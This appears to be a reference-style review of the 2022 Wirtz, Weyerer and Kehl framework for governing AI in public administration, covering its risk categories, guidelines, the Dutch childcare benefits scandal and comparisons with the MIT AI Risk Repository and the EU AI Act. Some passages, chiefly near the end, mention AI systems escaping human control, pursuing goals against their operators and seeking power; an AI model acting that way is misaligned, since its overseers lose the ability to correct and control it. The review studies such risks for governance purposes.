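# The Wirtz, Weyerer and Kehl framework of AI risks and guidelines (2022)

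## Where the framework came from and what it is for

The Wirtz, Weyerer and Kehl framework is a scheme for governing artificial intelligence (AI) in public administration. Bernd Wirtz, Jan Weyerer and Ines Kehl, of the German University of Administrative Sciences in Speyer, set it out in *Governance of artificial intelligence* (2022), an article in the journal *Government Information Quarterly*. They sorted the risks of AI into six categories, recommended measures for each category, and combined the risks and measures in a four-layer framework. It is intended for people who draw up and carry out AI strategies for public bodies.

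An AI risk is a possible harm connected with developing or using AI. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, who maintain a public database of such risks at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), define it in nearly the same way in *The AI Risk Repository* (2026), as "the possibility of an unfortunate occurrence" that comes with developing or deploying AI. The first round of the MIT review covered 43 documents, and the reviewers found an explicit definition of risk in only three. The 2022 paper was among the other 40.

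In the 2022 framework, a guideline is a recommended measure for addressing a category of risk. AI governance means the rules, bodies and procedures people use to steer how AI is developed and used. A risk taxonomy sorts risks into categories and subcategories. The framework contains a taxonomy, and its guidelines and layers also cover what an office should do once it has found a risk.

### Why public administration needs its own account

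The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, notes in *Governing with Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that governments regulate AI, use it, and in some cases develop it. Unlike a bank that screens its customers with AI, a tax agency that screens taxpayers with AI is part of the same state that writes the rules for such screening.

Governments already make considerable use of AI. *European Landscape on the Use of Artificial Intelligence by the Public Sector* (Tangi, van Noordt and colleagues, 2022), a report for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, collected 686 cases from all 27 EU member states and some other European countries, and found that about a third were in daily operation. The Danish Business Authority runs a platform that estimates which companies are more likely to commit fraud. Estonia's unemployment insurance fund predicts jobseekers'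 chances of finding work, to help its consultants. In the summer and autumn of 2020, the Greek government tried out a system called Eva, which helped border staff choose which arriving travellers to test for COVID-19 when tests were scarce.

People subject to such systems usually cannot switch to another provider, which is one reason to hold a public body to a stricter standard than a shop. Tangi and colleagues add that the state has a distinct role and legal status, and that citizens expect more of it. But this argument has limits, because only a handful of the 686 cases involved adjudication, such as deciding who receives a social benefit. Most public-sector AI is used for more routine work, answering enquiries or sorting information for officials.

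In April 2021 the European Commission proposed the AI Act, a set of rules for AI that public bodies would themselves have to follow. Burnett-Davis (2025), in *Sustainable and responsible AI adoption*, a doctoral paper on local government, describes the dangers that Wirtz, Weyerer and Kehl had in mind: manipulation of public opinion, illegal surveillance with AI, and biased algorithms that deepen discrimination. Citizens look to the state for protection against the first, but the state itself may be responsible for the second and third. An account of AI risk for public administration therefore has to cover both the harm an authority could do and the harm it ought to prevent others from doing.

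### From four challenges to six categories

The Speyer group came to this in stages. Wirtz, Weyerer and Geyer (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Public Sector*, objected that earlier research had looked at applications of AI and at its difficulties separately and piecemeal. They put the two side by side. On one side stood ten areas of application, among them virtual agents, predictive analytics, process automation and the analysis of security threats. On the other stood four groups of challenges. A French-language summary, Université Laval's *Les applications et les défis de l'intelligence artificielle dans le secteur public*, gives the contents of each group:

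- Technology implementation covers the safety of systems, the quality and integration of data, the cost, and the supply of specialists.
- Law and regulation covers the governance of autonomous systems, responsibility for what they do, and privacy.
- Ethics covers the fit between machine decisions and human value judgements, moral dilemmas, discrimination, and the application of rules by machines.
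- Society covers jobs that AI replaces or changes, public trust, and new forms of dealing between people and machines and among machines.

In the 2019 scheme, the word "challenge" covers both obstacles for the office that wants to use AI, such as a shortage of specialists, and harms to the people the office serves, such as discrimination. This is useful to a manager who is planning a project and wants to know everything that could go wrong. It is less useful to a regulator, because nobody regulates a staff shortage the way they regulate discrimination.

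Wirtz, Weyerer and Geyer advised public managers to begin with small pilot projects that raise no serious ethical questions, that everyone involved can understand, and that are likely to succeed early. They also insisted that the challenges depend on one another, so managers have to weigh them together. The Laval summary notes that they treated regulation only superficially.

In the next paper, *The Dark Sides of Artificial Intelligence*, Wirtz, Weyerer and Sturm (2020) turned to regulation. They argued that governments lag behind the technology and can find few answers in the literature on how to respond. They analysed the challenges of AI and earlier approaches to regulating it, and combined this analysis with regulation theory (the study of why and how states make and enforce rules) to build an integrated framework for AI governance. The framework was meant to guide the regulation of AI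 and its applications.

The 2022 paper takes something from each predecessor. It keeps the 2019 scheme's four headings of technology, law, ethics and society, somewhat widened, and adds two more, one for economic matters and one for information and communication. At least the second of these covers new topics. According to Burnett-Davis, it mainly concerns disinformation and computational propaganda (automated political messaging), neither of which appears among the 2019 subtopics. The 2022 paper also replaces the word "challenge" with "risk", which shifts attention from obstacles to harms. It has guidelines for each category, while the 2019 paper gave general advice.

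In their 2020 paper, Wirtz, Weyerer and Sturm designed a guide to the regulatory process. Wirtz, Weyerer and Kehl instead used a risk management process to connect particular risks to particular guidelines, and ended with a layer on how to put "customised risk mitigation guidelines" into effect. An official who cannot make law but must decide whether a chatbot may go live next month could find some use in that. Burnett-Davis, too, thinks the practical guidelines distinguish this framework from others for the public sector.

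### What a literature analysis can and cannot establish

Wirtz, Weyerer and Kehl describe their method as an "in-depth literature analysis" in three steps. They first identified risks and guidelines in existing publications. They then classified both under the same six headings, so that every category of risk has a category of guidelines with the same name. Finally, they worked these out in more detail and transferred them into the four-layered framework.

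Wirtz, Weyerer and Geyer based their 2019 synthesis on 30 articles, according to Université Laval. They searched academic search engines and then followed up the references in the results, a technique known as snowballing. Sixteen publications supplied the ten areas of application and seventeen supplied the four challenges, so a few must have supplied both. Thirty articles is a small base for a scheme that other researchers went on to use widely, though there may not have been much more to find on AI in government in 2019.

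A review of this kind mostly shows what authors discuss. If several of them independently warn that responsibility is unclear when an automated decision goes wrong, an administration that has never considered the matter has missed a known problem. A good synthesis protects against such oversights and gives data scientists, lawyers and department heads a shared vocabulary. Both benefits are useful to a public body that is starting from nothing.

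The framework does not show how likely or severe a harm is. Suppose twenty articles discuss biased algorithms and two discuss systems that fail when an old database changes its format. Those counts reflect what researchers find interesting or publishable. A town hall might have the second problem every month and the first rarely, or the reverse, and the counts would be the same. Slattery and colleagues, who conducted a far larger review, acknowledge that their database could not capture the likelihood of risks, their severity, or how one risk affects another. They also acknowledge that deciding how much attention each risk should get requires evidence that a review of taxonomies does not supply.

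Université Laval similarly concludes in its summary of the 2019 paper that the paper's conceptual approach supports neither empirical statements nor causal conclusions. The 2022 paper has the same weakness because it also derives its concepts from publications, and this affects the guidelines as much as the risks. A guideline enters the framework because authors recommend it. To find out whether it reduces the harm, someone would have to try it in a working administration and compare the results with those of an administration that did not use it.

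The literature behind the framework gives an office with money for two measures this year no reason to prefer one category to another. The office has to find that reason in its own complaint files, an audit, or the experience of offices that have run similar systems.

### What researchers found in the field

Some of that experience is on record, but for the 2019 scheme rather than its successor. In 2023 Luca Tangi, Colin van Noordt and A. Paula Rodriguez Müller applied the scheme's four challenges to case studies of AI in public organisations. Burnett-Davis reports that they found the scheme worked in practice and that the importance of each challenge varied with the setting. They also added a fifth challenge, organisational and cultural change, because public organisations struggled to work out which structures, processes and tasks they needed to take up AI.

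Tangi and van Noordt had done similar case work for the 2022 European report, and it shows how researchers find such a challenge. The team studied eight projects. Besides the Danish, Greek and Estonian systems, these were street-noise monitoring in Leuven, the correction of digitised newspapers at Luxembourg's national library, rubbish detection in Amsterdam, automatic subtitles at the Finnish tax administration, and income estimates at the Spanish tax agency. For each project, they reviewed what was available online and interviewed at least one person who had worked on it. Five of the systems were in use at the time, one was in development, and two had stopped.

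Amsterdam, for example, mounted smartphones on vehicles and used image recognition to spot rubbish in the streets. To train the system, the city drew on employees who usually collected the rubbish, because they knew what the software had to recognise. Someone had to release them from their normal duties and approve a data science team. Neither task is a matter of technology, law or ethics, and such staffing decisions don't fit well under "society" either.

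The same report also complicates the advice to start with small pilots. Tangi and colleagues observed that many public-sector AI projects end after a short trial because they run out of money, raise legal concerns, or never become part of the organisation's ordinary work. A pilot chosen because it can succeed quickly may pass all its tests and still end for one of these reasons.

The team picked eight projects that had detailed information on the web and a contact person they could reach, and they state that the eight are not Europe's best practices. They interviewed people involved in the projects, who know a great deal about reluctant managers and missing data but less about what it is like to be a citizen whom the system has misjudged. Interviews with such people were very likely to turn up organisational trouble. The finding is still believable, but these interviews test the obstacles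 in the 2019 scheme better than they test the harms, and they leave the likelihood of those harms about as uncertain as the literature does.

*Exploring the challenges for artificial intelligence adoption and implementation* (2026), a Joint Research Centre study based on eight European cases, refines the 2019 categories and again treats organisational and cultural change as a separate category. It describes the trustworthiness of AI as a challenge that spans public acceptance, legal compliance, technical feasibility and organisational habits. It also distinguishes the difficulties of adopting a system from those that arise once it is running.

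None of the 2022 framework's six categories has organisational change in its name. The shift from challenges to risks may explain this, since an office that cannot reorganise itself faces an obstacle but has not yet harmed anyone. But the guidelines need people to carry them out, and one that calls for checking algorithms for bias will change very little if no one in the office has the time or authority to do it.

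## The authors' case: six categories of risk, each matched with guidelines

The best reason for matching risks with guidelines, as Wirtz, Weyerer and Kehl did, is that even an office with someone who has the time and authority to act needs to know what that person should do. A list of risks alone is not much help with this. An official who reads that biased data can lead to discrimination learns what to worry about, but not what task to give a colleague.

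The framework matches each category of risk with a group of guidelines, though, rather than each individual risk with a specific measure. An agency facing a particular risk therefore knows which group to consult but still has to find a guideline in it that fits.

### The six categories

An overview from Slattery and colleagues' MIT AI Risk Repository (2025) gives example risks for each category. Burnett-Davis is more useful on the guidelines, and also sorted 26 journal articles on AI in the public sector, published from 2020 to 2024, under the six headings. The results give some idea of which categories other researchers have advice for and which they don't.

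Technological, data and analytical risks arise from how a system works and from the data behind it. PromptRiskDB's *Technological, Data and Analytical AI Risks*, a page in an online catalogue of AI threats, reproduces the paper's own definition. It begins with loss of control: when a system decides by itself, people have no influence over the decision or its consequences. This wording covers both a benefits system that stops a payment before any official has looked at the case and a far more capable system that nobody can switch off. The definition also includes programming errors, which happen because programmers lack expertise or because a system has become too complex and opaque to follow. It ends with missing, poor or biased data. For example, a fraud model trained on a business authority's past inspections will find fraud in restaurants if inspectors mostly visited restaurants.

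The guidelines for this category aim to keep people in control of AI systems as an agency introduces and runs them. Burnett-Davis adds monitoring and auditing tools from the wider literature, and notes that Japan's government has issued guidelines under which organisations that adopt AI disclose their algorithms and training data.

Informational and communicational risks concern what people get to read, hear and say. The MIT AI Risk Repository gives manipulation and censorship as examples. Someone might circulate a fake recording of a mayor announcing, two days before an election, that a polling station has moved. The matching guidelines call for detecting and curbing disinformation and computational propaganda. An authority has to apply them carefully, because a filter that deletes false messages will also delete some true ones, and censorship is itself a risk in this category. Burnett-Davis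 found that only one of the 26 articles discussed such risks, describing them as threats to democracy, and that none gave guidelines against them.

Economic risks include the misuse of market power and the disruption of the labour market. A city that keeps all its case files in one supplier's software may have to accept whatever price the supplier asks at renewal, because moving the files would cost even more. The guidelines call for transparency at several levels in all AI processes, and for measures to soften the effects on employment. Transparency might expose an unfair price, but it does very little for a clerk who has lost a job. Burnett-Davis describes the labour-market guidelines in the literature as merely conceptual.

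Social risks include discrimination and unemployment, so the framework covers jobs under two headings. A jobseeker model like Estonia's would discriminate if it rated older people's chances low and consultants then spent less time with them. The guidelines task government with limiting the harm AI does to people's privacy, safety and finances. In Burnett-Davis's summary, the social and ethical guidelines are closely connected and together include citizen participation, campaigns to raise awareness of data security, and programmes that help people back into work after AI has replaced them.

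The ethical category rests on the claims that AI cannot reflect human qualities such as fairness and accountability, and that people struggle to define the values they want it to follow. For example, a city that uses software to allocate nursery places could hold a lottery that gives every family an equal chance, or it could put the neediest first. Many parents would call either rule fair, and someone has to choose one before the software can apply it. The main guideline is a binding code of conduct that protects human rights. Such a code can forbid sorting families by ethnicity, but the city council would still have to decide between the lottery and the ranking by need.

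Legal and regulatory risks come from law that is missing or poorly designed. The MIT AI Risk Repository's examples include undefined liability ("Who compensates victims?"). If a town's driverless shuttle hits a cyclist, the town, the manufacturer and the software supplier may each blame the others. The guidelines recommend closing such gaps, setting up a supervisory authority and agreeing on general principles for regulating AI. All 26 articles in Burnett-Davis's review discuss guidelines of this kind. Several propose using soft law (standards, certificates and codes of conduct that no court enforces) until legislators act. EU legislators have since done so with the AI Act of 2024.

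None of the six categories includes power-seeking by AI systems among its examples, though other frameworks in the MIT overview list it as a separate risk.

Different people would have to carry out these guidelines. A department head can order an audit or require a caseworker to review each decision, but cannot create a supervisory authority, rewrite liability law or retrain a region's unemployed. The technological guidelines are therefore the most practical for an ordinary office, while the legal ones mostly require action by parliament. This is less of a fault in a framework for the whole public sector, which includes ministries, than it would be in a manual for a town hall.

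### From risks to action: the four layers

Wirtz, Weyerer and Kehl name four things in their summary of the framework: the risks, the guidelines, a "risk management and guidance process" that links them, and an "AI governance layer". These appear to be the four layers. They are divided by stage of work, while the layers in an older model by Gasser and Almeida (2017), which Burnett-Davis also reviews, are divided by subject into technical foundations, ethics, and society and law.

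At the risk layer, an agency lists what could go wrong under each of the six headings for a system it uses or wants to use. The headings are most useful to narrow specialists. A data scientist, for example, will think of data quality without help but may never have considered who would compensate a citizen for a mistake.

The guideline layer states the possible measures in general terms. For example, "Keep control of AI systems" could apply equally to a parking app or a police database, so nobody can carry it out as written.

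The risk management and guidance process connects the risks to the guidelines. In risk management generally, an organisation identifies a risk, estimates how likely and how serious it is, decides whether to accept, reduce or avoid it, and later checks whether its measures worked. The guidelines apply when it has decided to reduce a risk and wants to know how. An agency has to use its own records to estimate how likely and how serious the risk is.

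Finally, in the governance layer, agencies carry out "customised" guidelines. An agency has to rewrite the general guideline for its own system, so "keep control of AI systems" might become "do not stop a payment until a caseworker who can overrule the model has read the file". The agency then needs someone responsible for that instruction, enough caseworkers to read the files, and a check on whether they read them or just click "confirm".

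### The framework applied to Dutch childcare benefits

In 2013 the Dutch tax authority, which also pays out childcare benefit, began to score claims with a self-learning model that estimated how likely each was to be wrong or fraudulent. Staff then examined the claims with the highest scores. The model took into account whether a claimant was a Dutch national. Amnesty International later reported that staff did not learn why a claim had scored high. Parents who had made small mistakes, or none, had to pay back whole years of benefit, often tens of thousands of euros. In 2020 the Dutch Data Protection Authority found the tax authority's use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory, and in January 2021 the government resigned over the affair.

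The model was only part of the problem. Investigators also pursued parents as a group for using a particular childcare agency. For years, the tax authority and the highest administrative court interpreted the law as requiring full repayment even for a minor error.

An official who had the 2022 framework and wanted to prevent a repetition could begin by filing the harms and looking up the guidelines.

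| Harm | Category | Guideline | What the official still has to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model treated foreign nationality as a sign of risk | Technological, data and analytical (bias) | Monitor and audit the system | Which groups to compare, and how large a difference is too large |
| Staff could not see why a claim scored high | Technological, data and analytical (opacity) | Keep people in control of the system | Whether to use a model that staff cannot question |
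| Families fell into debt | Social (financial harm) | Limit the financial harm that AI causes | Whether to keep paying while an investigation runs |
| A small error could cost a whole year's benefit | Ethical (fairness) | Adopt a binding code of conduct | What repayment is fair, and what to do if the law demands more |
| Parents waited years for compensation | Legal and regulatory (liability) | Close legal gaps and set up a supervisory authority | Whom to approach, since an office can do neither itself |

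Sorting the problems into categories already takes some judgement. The use of nationality could go under either the social category, where the MIT AI Risk Repository puts discrimination, or the ethical one, where Burnett-Davis puts it. The economic category covers markets and jobs, so it stays empty even though families lost a great deal of money. The information and communication category is also empty.

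The next step is the risk management process, which involves calculations for which the official needs data. Suppose, using invented figures, that 200 out of 10,000 claims are wrong. The model flags 160 of these, along with 980 of the 9,800 correct claims. Staff must then examine 1,140 claims, and in 86% of them the family has done nothing wrong. If the office raises the score at which it flags a claim, the model might flag 100 of the wrong claims and 196 of the correct ones. This would spare 784 innocent families an investigation but let 60 more wrong claims through, or about one for every 13 families spared.

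The guidelines don't settle whether that exchange is a good one, which depends largely on what an investigation does to a family. Bothering many innocent people may be acceptable if a caseworker only calls to ask for a missing receipt, but not if payments stop on the day the model flags a claim. The decision about payments, listed in the table under social risks, therefore changes how serious the model's errors are, so the official has to consider the two together even though they are in different categories.

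The official then customises the guidelines. Caseworkers see which features of a claim raised its score. The model no longer uses nationality. Payments continue until a caseworker has found an error and the family has had a chance to reply. Every month, someone compares how often the model flags Dutch and foreign parents. The agency assigns and funds this work at the governance layer.

Two of these measures, auditing for bias and protecting privacy, can conflict. A model without access to nationality may still pick out foreign parents by other signs, such as their address. To check for this, the office needs to know which parents are foreign, which is hard to do if an official has deleted that information to protect their privacy. Both guidelines are sound, and the framework does not rank one above the other, so the official will probably need a lawyer, and perhaps an outside auditor who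 holds the sensitive data separately.

The framework might not have prevented the scandal. An office that had worked through the table in 2013 would very likely have asked about nationality, but it is much less clear that it would have acted on the answer. In 2017 Sandra Palmen, a lawyer inside the tax authority, wrote in a memo that it had treated one group of parents wrongly and should compensate them. The authority did not follow her advice. By then it lacked the will to change course, and a better list of risks and measures would not have changed that.

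### Taking advice from the firms that governments regulate

Burnett-Davis reports that Wirtz, Weyerer and Kehl suggest governments draw on the expertise of large technology firms, because new AI technologies are complicated and hard to regulate. The firms' knowledge would help governments cope with both the risks and the demands of regulation.

Governments that take advice from these firms also have to regulate them. A firm that helps to write rules can steer officials towards ones that it already meets and its smaller competitors do not, and the framework's own economic category includes the misuse of market power. Even when the advice is honest, officials who always ask the firm never learn to judge its answers. These concerns are common in the literature. Burnett-Davis describes a field in which a few corporations dominate and governments depend on private suppliers, and a framework on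 generative AI by Nah and colleagues (2023), also in the MIT overview, lists "information asymmetries between technology giants and regulators" as a challenge for governance.

A defender of the advice can reply that governments already depend on private firms. They buy their systems from these firms, and much of what a regulator would want to know about how a model works exists only inside the company that trained it. A regulator that keeps away from the company stays ignorant without becoming more independent. On this view, the information asymmetry is a reason to get firms to share what they know, and governments can do this through procurement. Dor and Coglianese (2021), whose proposal Burnett-Davis takes up, suggest contracts that require suppliers to provide adequate information about their algorithms. The OECD's *Governing with Artificial Intelligence* likewise counts procurement and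 partnerships among what enables governments to use AI well, but it pairs them with guardrails such as transparency, risk management and oversight.

The reply is convincing for purchasing, because a supplier that wants the contract has a reason to disclose information, and a city can refuse to sign if it won't. It is weaker for rule-making, because a ministry that asks a firm to comment on a draft law has no contract to withhold. The ministry needs people who can tell whether the firm's objections are technical or commercial, and it has to find them on its own staff, at universities or among the firm's competitors. Purchasing offices need such people too, since a clause that obliges a supplier to disclose its training data is of little use if nobody in the office can interpret the data. Small towns have hardly any bargaining power against a large supplier, and may get such a clause only if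 they buy together.

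## The case for sorting risks by cause or by harm

Most of the six categories in the 2022 framework are named after fields, such as economics, ethics and law. These names help an official decide which expert to call, but they are less useful for working out what caused a problem, whom it hurts or how urgent it is. Other classifications of AI risk start from those questions.

### Recording causes and harms separately

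A housing office's scoring model might put immigrants at the bottom of the waiting list because an official told the programmers to mark them down, or because it was trained on decades of decisions by prejudiced clerks. The families wait just as long in either case, but the office would need to stop the official in the first and correct the training data in the second.

This is the best argument for recording causes separately from harms, as Slattery and colleagues do in the MIT AI Risk Repository. They classify causes by whether people or an AI system bring the risk about, whether the outcome is intended, and whether the risk arises before or after the system is deployed. They sort harms into seven domains, such as privacy and security, divided into 24 subdomains. Both versions of the housing case belong in the unfair discrimination subdomain. The official's order would count as human, intentional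 and pre-deployment, while the learned prejudice would probably count as AI, unintentional and post-deployment.

The team found 17,288 records and used software that chose which ones to screen next based on the team's earlier decisions. It read 91 documents in full, kept 43 in the first round, and copied out their risks word for word. To sort the risks, it started from two existing taxonomies, one by Roman Yampolskiy (2016) on how AI becomes dangerous and one by Laura Weidinger and colleagues (2022) on the harms of language models. Coders tried these on a sample of risks, changed the categories where something did not fit, and repeated this until every relevant risk had a place. The team kept two taxonomies because specific harms did not fit into the causal categories, which were too broad to be much use alone.

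By March 2026 the repository held 1,725 risks from 74 documents. Of the risks they could classify, the coders attributed 42% to AI systems and 38% to people. They placed 62% after deployment and 13% before it. Slattery and colleagues suggest that regulators could use such figures to target their measures, setting training requirements for risks that people cause and technical standards for risks that AI causes.

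The repository's coders followed each document's wording, so they attributed a risk to AI if the sentence began "the model generates", even if a developer had chosen bad data. The share of risks attributed to AI was 51% in the first version, from August 2024, and fell by nine points as the team added documents. A regulator can learn something from these figures about how people write about AI, but hardly anything about where accidents come from. The coding of a single risk is more useful, because an official using it has to ask who or what is responsible before choosing a measure.

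In the MIT coding, the 2022 framework includes risks caused by people and by AI, intended and unintended, before and after deployment. The coders placed none of the risks in the authors' 2020 paper before deployment. But the 2022 framework's six categories don't separate risks by cause, so an official who uses them has to ask about the cause as an extra step.

### Looking for technical sources

André Steimers and Moritz Schneider (2022) classify the features that can make an AI system go wrong. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Sources of Risk of AI Systems* (2025), a summary of their paper, divides these features into two groups. One concerns ethical aspects: fairness, privacy, and the degree of automation and control. The other concerns reliability and robustness, and includes the complexity of the task and its surroundings, transparency, security, hardware, and the maturity of the technology.

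Sorting risks by source lets engineers examine a source before anyone has suffered harm. A city that wants cameras to find rubbish in the streets can ask whether the system was trained on pictures of snow, and can test it on some. The city could not work out what to test from an entry for "unreliable results" on a list of harms. Steimers and Schneider also build their sources into a process for assessing a system's risks, so their list leads to practical work, as the guidelines in the 2022 framework are meant to.

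The approach mostly leaves out people who make bad use of a system that works well. The coders at MIT attributed none of the paper's risks to a person or to anyone's intention, and placed none in the domain of malicious actors and misuse. If a police force tracked journalists with an accurate, secure and well-explained face recognition system, inspectors looking for technical sources of risk would find little wrong. They would also have missed the harsh Dutch repayment rule, which came from the authorities' reading of the law.

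### Grading uses by level of risk

The drafters of the EU's AI Act had to decide how strictly to treat each use of AI. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, the European Commission's original proposal distinguished unacceptable, high and limited risk. The Act bans certain practices and sets detailed requirements for high-risk uses, such as deciding who is eligible for public benefits. For an ordinary chatbot, the main duty is to tell people that they are dealing with a machine. General-purpose models, which can serve thousands of uses, have separate rules that depend on their capabilities.

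Grading can help an office with little money decide which uses of AI to check most carefully. The office might use the same language model to summarise letters in one department and recommend benefit cuts in another, and it should spend far more effort checking the second use. The six categories don't show which use should come first. Both could raise technological, ethical and legal risks, and an official who filled in all six headings for each would end up with two lists of similar length.

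But operators who know a system's risk level still need to find out what might go wrong and why. Two systems may both be rated high-risk because one could wrongly deny someone a benefit and the other could wrongly deny someone a job, yet have nothing else in common. Deciding where to draw the lines between levels is also a political matter, and suppliers have good reason to argue that their own products belong just below the line for a higher level.

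The EU has delayed the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, which were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* reports that the amending regulation, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026. Leaseurope's *New application dates high-risk AI system rules* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems embedded in products. The transparency duties already apply, since they kept their date of 2 August 2026, according to COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. The amendment also banned AI systems that generate material depicting child sexual abuse or intimate images of people without their explicit consent. These bans took effect on 2 December 2026, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by AKOS, the Slovenian communications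 regulator.

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the changes more cosmetic than real. Raposo argues that the Act overregulates and demands too much of high-risk systems, and that the EU has only given itself more time. A benefits agency that introduces a stand-alone scoring system this winter will have about a year before the high-risk requirements apply. Until then, it still needs a way to find and reduce the risks, and it could use the 2022 framework.

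### How much of the field the 2022 framework covers

In August 2024 the MIT coders found risks from 14 of the 23 subdomains they then used (61%) in the 2022 framework. It ranked joint third for breadth among the coded documents, whose median was 7. The authors' 2020 paper also covered 7. The 2022 framework kept all seven and added privacy, security, cyberattacks and weapons, concentration of power, the devaluation of human work, competition between developers, and AI that pursues goals of its own.

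The detailed coding from 2026 shows which subdomains the framework misses. The examples here are invented, and the percentages come from the 2024 review unless marked otherwise.

| Subdomain without a match | What it could mean for a public body | Documents that cover it |
|---|---|---|
| False or misleading information | A chatbot gives the wrong deadline for an appeal | 39% |
| Toxic content | A school's chatbot insults a pupil | 34% |
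| Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | A caller with a cloned voice poses as a tax inspector | 34% |
| Environmental harm | A ministry's data centre draws on scarce water | 32% |
| Lack of transparency | A caseworker cannot explain a refusal | 27% |
| Unequal performance across groups | A telephone system misunderstands callers with an accent | 20% |
| Dangerous capabilities | A model can break into other agencies' computers | 20% |
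| Pollution of the information ecosystem | Neighbours read incompatible, personalised accounts of one council vote | 12% |
| AI welfare and rights | An agency mistreats a system that can suffer | 2% |
| Multi-agent risks | Two agencies' AI agents set off each other's fraud alarms | 7% (2026) |

The framework covers the six subdomains that appear most often in the 2024 review. Of the subdomains it omits, false or misleading information is the most common in the review and the most awkward for a public body today. The framework's informational category covers deliberate disinformation, which the MIT coders count as misuse, but not unintended errors, such as a chatbot inventing an appeal deadline. Such errors were less familiar when the paper appeared in 2022, since OpenAI released ChatGPT only at the end of that year.

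The framework's omission of lack of transparency is more doubtful, because it does mention opacity, though only as a reason for programming errors. Slattery and colleagues put each risk into the single subdomain that seemed most relevant, so they may well have counted this passage under unreliable systems. An empty cell in their table can therefore mean that a paper covers a subject as part of another one.

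A filled cell can also mean little, because a sentence on cyberattacks earns the same mark as a chapter. Hammond and colleagues' *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) has only one mark out of a possible 24, for the whole report's subject. An agency that plans to let its AI agents negotiate with a supplier's agents should read that report before the broader ones. The coding covers only risks, so it doesn't assess the 2022 framework's guidelines.

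In the March 2026 version, documents cover 8 of the 24 subdomains on average. The 2022 framework still covers 14, now 58%, which ties it for ninth place. Some later documents cover more, up to 20, but none covers all 24. Fourteen is a good result for a paper that was written for public administration and came before most of the other documents. An office could still use the ten subdomains it misses as an extra checklist, starting with false information if the office runs a chatbot.

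### Whether the six categories keep risks apart

A broad framework is of limited use if officials cannot tell which category a risk belongs in. The most direct evidence on this comes from Burnett-Davis, who sorted recurring themes from 26 articles into the framework's six categories. Burnett-Davis searched three databases and removed duplicates and articles on other subjects from the 1,175 results. Of the remaining articles, 12 came from *Government Information Quarterly*, the journal that published the 2022 framework.

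Some closely related themes ended up far apart:

- Bias is a technological risk, but discrimination is an ethical one.
- Job displacement is a social risk, but the labour market and the workforce are economic ones.
- Autonomous algorithms appear among the legal risks, although the guidelines for controlling them are technological.

The last of these is the biggest problem for a framework that matches risks with guidelines by category. If an official files an autonomous system under "legal", the guidelines listed there will not include the advice to keep people in control of it.

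The six categories may overlap because they mix several principles of classification. "Technological, data and analytical" mostly describes where a problem starts. "Social" and "economic" describe whom or what it harms, and "legal and regulatory" largely describes the lack of a remedy. A hiring model that is biased because of poor data can shut women out of jobs and leave them with nobody to sue, which places it in at least three categories. If the categories were all causes or all harms, fewer risks would belong in more than one.

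Sorting risks by cause or by harm would still leave some overlap. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that their domains overlap, and that AI-generated disinformation could belong under either misinformation or misuse. Their domain for the safety and limitations of AI systems includes dangerous capabilities and a lack of transparency, which are closer to causes than to harms. They noted in 2024 that their database does not separate a risk such as poor training from the harm it leads to. They also code causes separately, which partly makes up for this because an official can see that two entries in different domains have the same origin.

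Burnett-Davis also made the table alone, and concedes that the results can be subjective and need further validation. Another reader might have grouped bias with discrimination, and the MIT overview puts discrimination under social risks instead.

The same study found that no reviewed article offered guidelines against informational risks, but this finding needs some caution for a different reason. The search combined terms for government with "AI policy", "AI governance" and "data governance". Someone who studies how to detect fake recordings before an election might use none of these terms. The finding is good evidence that researchers on AI in public administration had neglected the subject, and an official should look for advice on it in research on elections and the media.

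### When overlap matters, and how to find out

Overlap between categories may do little harm if a government uses them to assign responsibilities. A data scientist can correct a biased dataset, while an equality officer deals with the people the system has rejected. On this view, bias and discrimination should be in separate categories because they require different people to act. Similarly, a city's personnel department can retrain the city's clerks, while the labour ministry deals with clerks employed elsewhere. Overlap is also safer than a gap that leaves no office aware of a problem.

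This is a good defence, but it depends on the offices talking to each other. If the data scientist assumes discrimination is a matter for the equality officer, and the equality officer assumes a biased model is a matter for the data scientist, nobody takes responsibility for the problem even though it is listed under two headings. The defence also fails when someone counts the risks in each category. Suppose one agency files unfair refusals under "ethical" and another files them under "social". A ministry that compares their totals will believe the agencies have different problems, and may give them different budgets.

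A fairly cheap experiment could show how serious this is. Researchers could give officials from several agencies the definitions of the six categories and the same 100 descriptions of risks, and have each official sort them alone. The usual measure of agreement between two such coders is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of risks that both coders put in the same category, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each category. A kappa of 1 would mean perfect agreement, and 0 would mean no more agreement than chance. Suppose two officials agree on 70 of the 100 risks. If both use all six categories equally often, they would agree on about 17 by chance, and kappa is 0.64. If both put 60 risks under "technological" and 8 under each of the other categories, they would agree on about 39 by chance, and kappa falls to 0.51.

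The researchers should also ask each official which office ought to act on each risk. If officials disagree about the category but agree about the office, the overlap is mostly harmless. If they disagree about both, the defence fails by its own standard. High agreement would not prove that the categories are useful, because officials would also agree almost perfectly when applying an arbitrary rule, such as sorting risks by the first letter of their names.

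Nobody seems to have published such a test of the six categories. Slattery and colleagues have not run one with outside coders for their taxonomies either, though they recommend it as future work. In a trial, two members of their team agreed on 21 of 23 decisions about which documents to include, but a single reviewer coded each risk. The count of 14 subdomains for the 2022 framework therefore also depends on individual judgements, and a second coder might have counted 12 or 16.

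## Does the framework cover the risks of advanced AI?

The MIT coders found 14 subdomains in the 2022 framework, including AI that pursues its own goals in conflict with human goals. This subdomain bears most directly on advanced AI, meaning highly capable, general and increasingly autonomous systems. The coders' table marks only that the subdomain is present, so readers can still disagree about how well the framework deals with such systems.

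A critic would say that the framework omits most of what matters. An official who reads it learns that people can lose control of an AI system, but not why a system would act against its operators' wishes or which abilities would make that dangerous. A defender would answer that the framework names the risk, and that a benefits agency needs little more than that and an instruction to keep people in charge, because agencies don't train large models and don't need a theory of how training goes wrong.

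### What the 2022 paper has on loss of control

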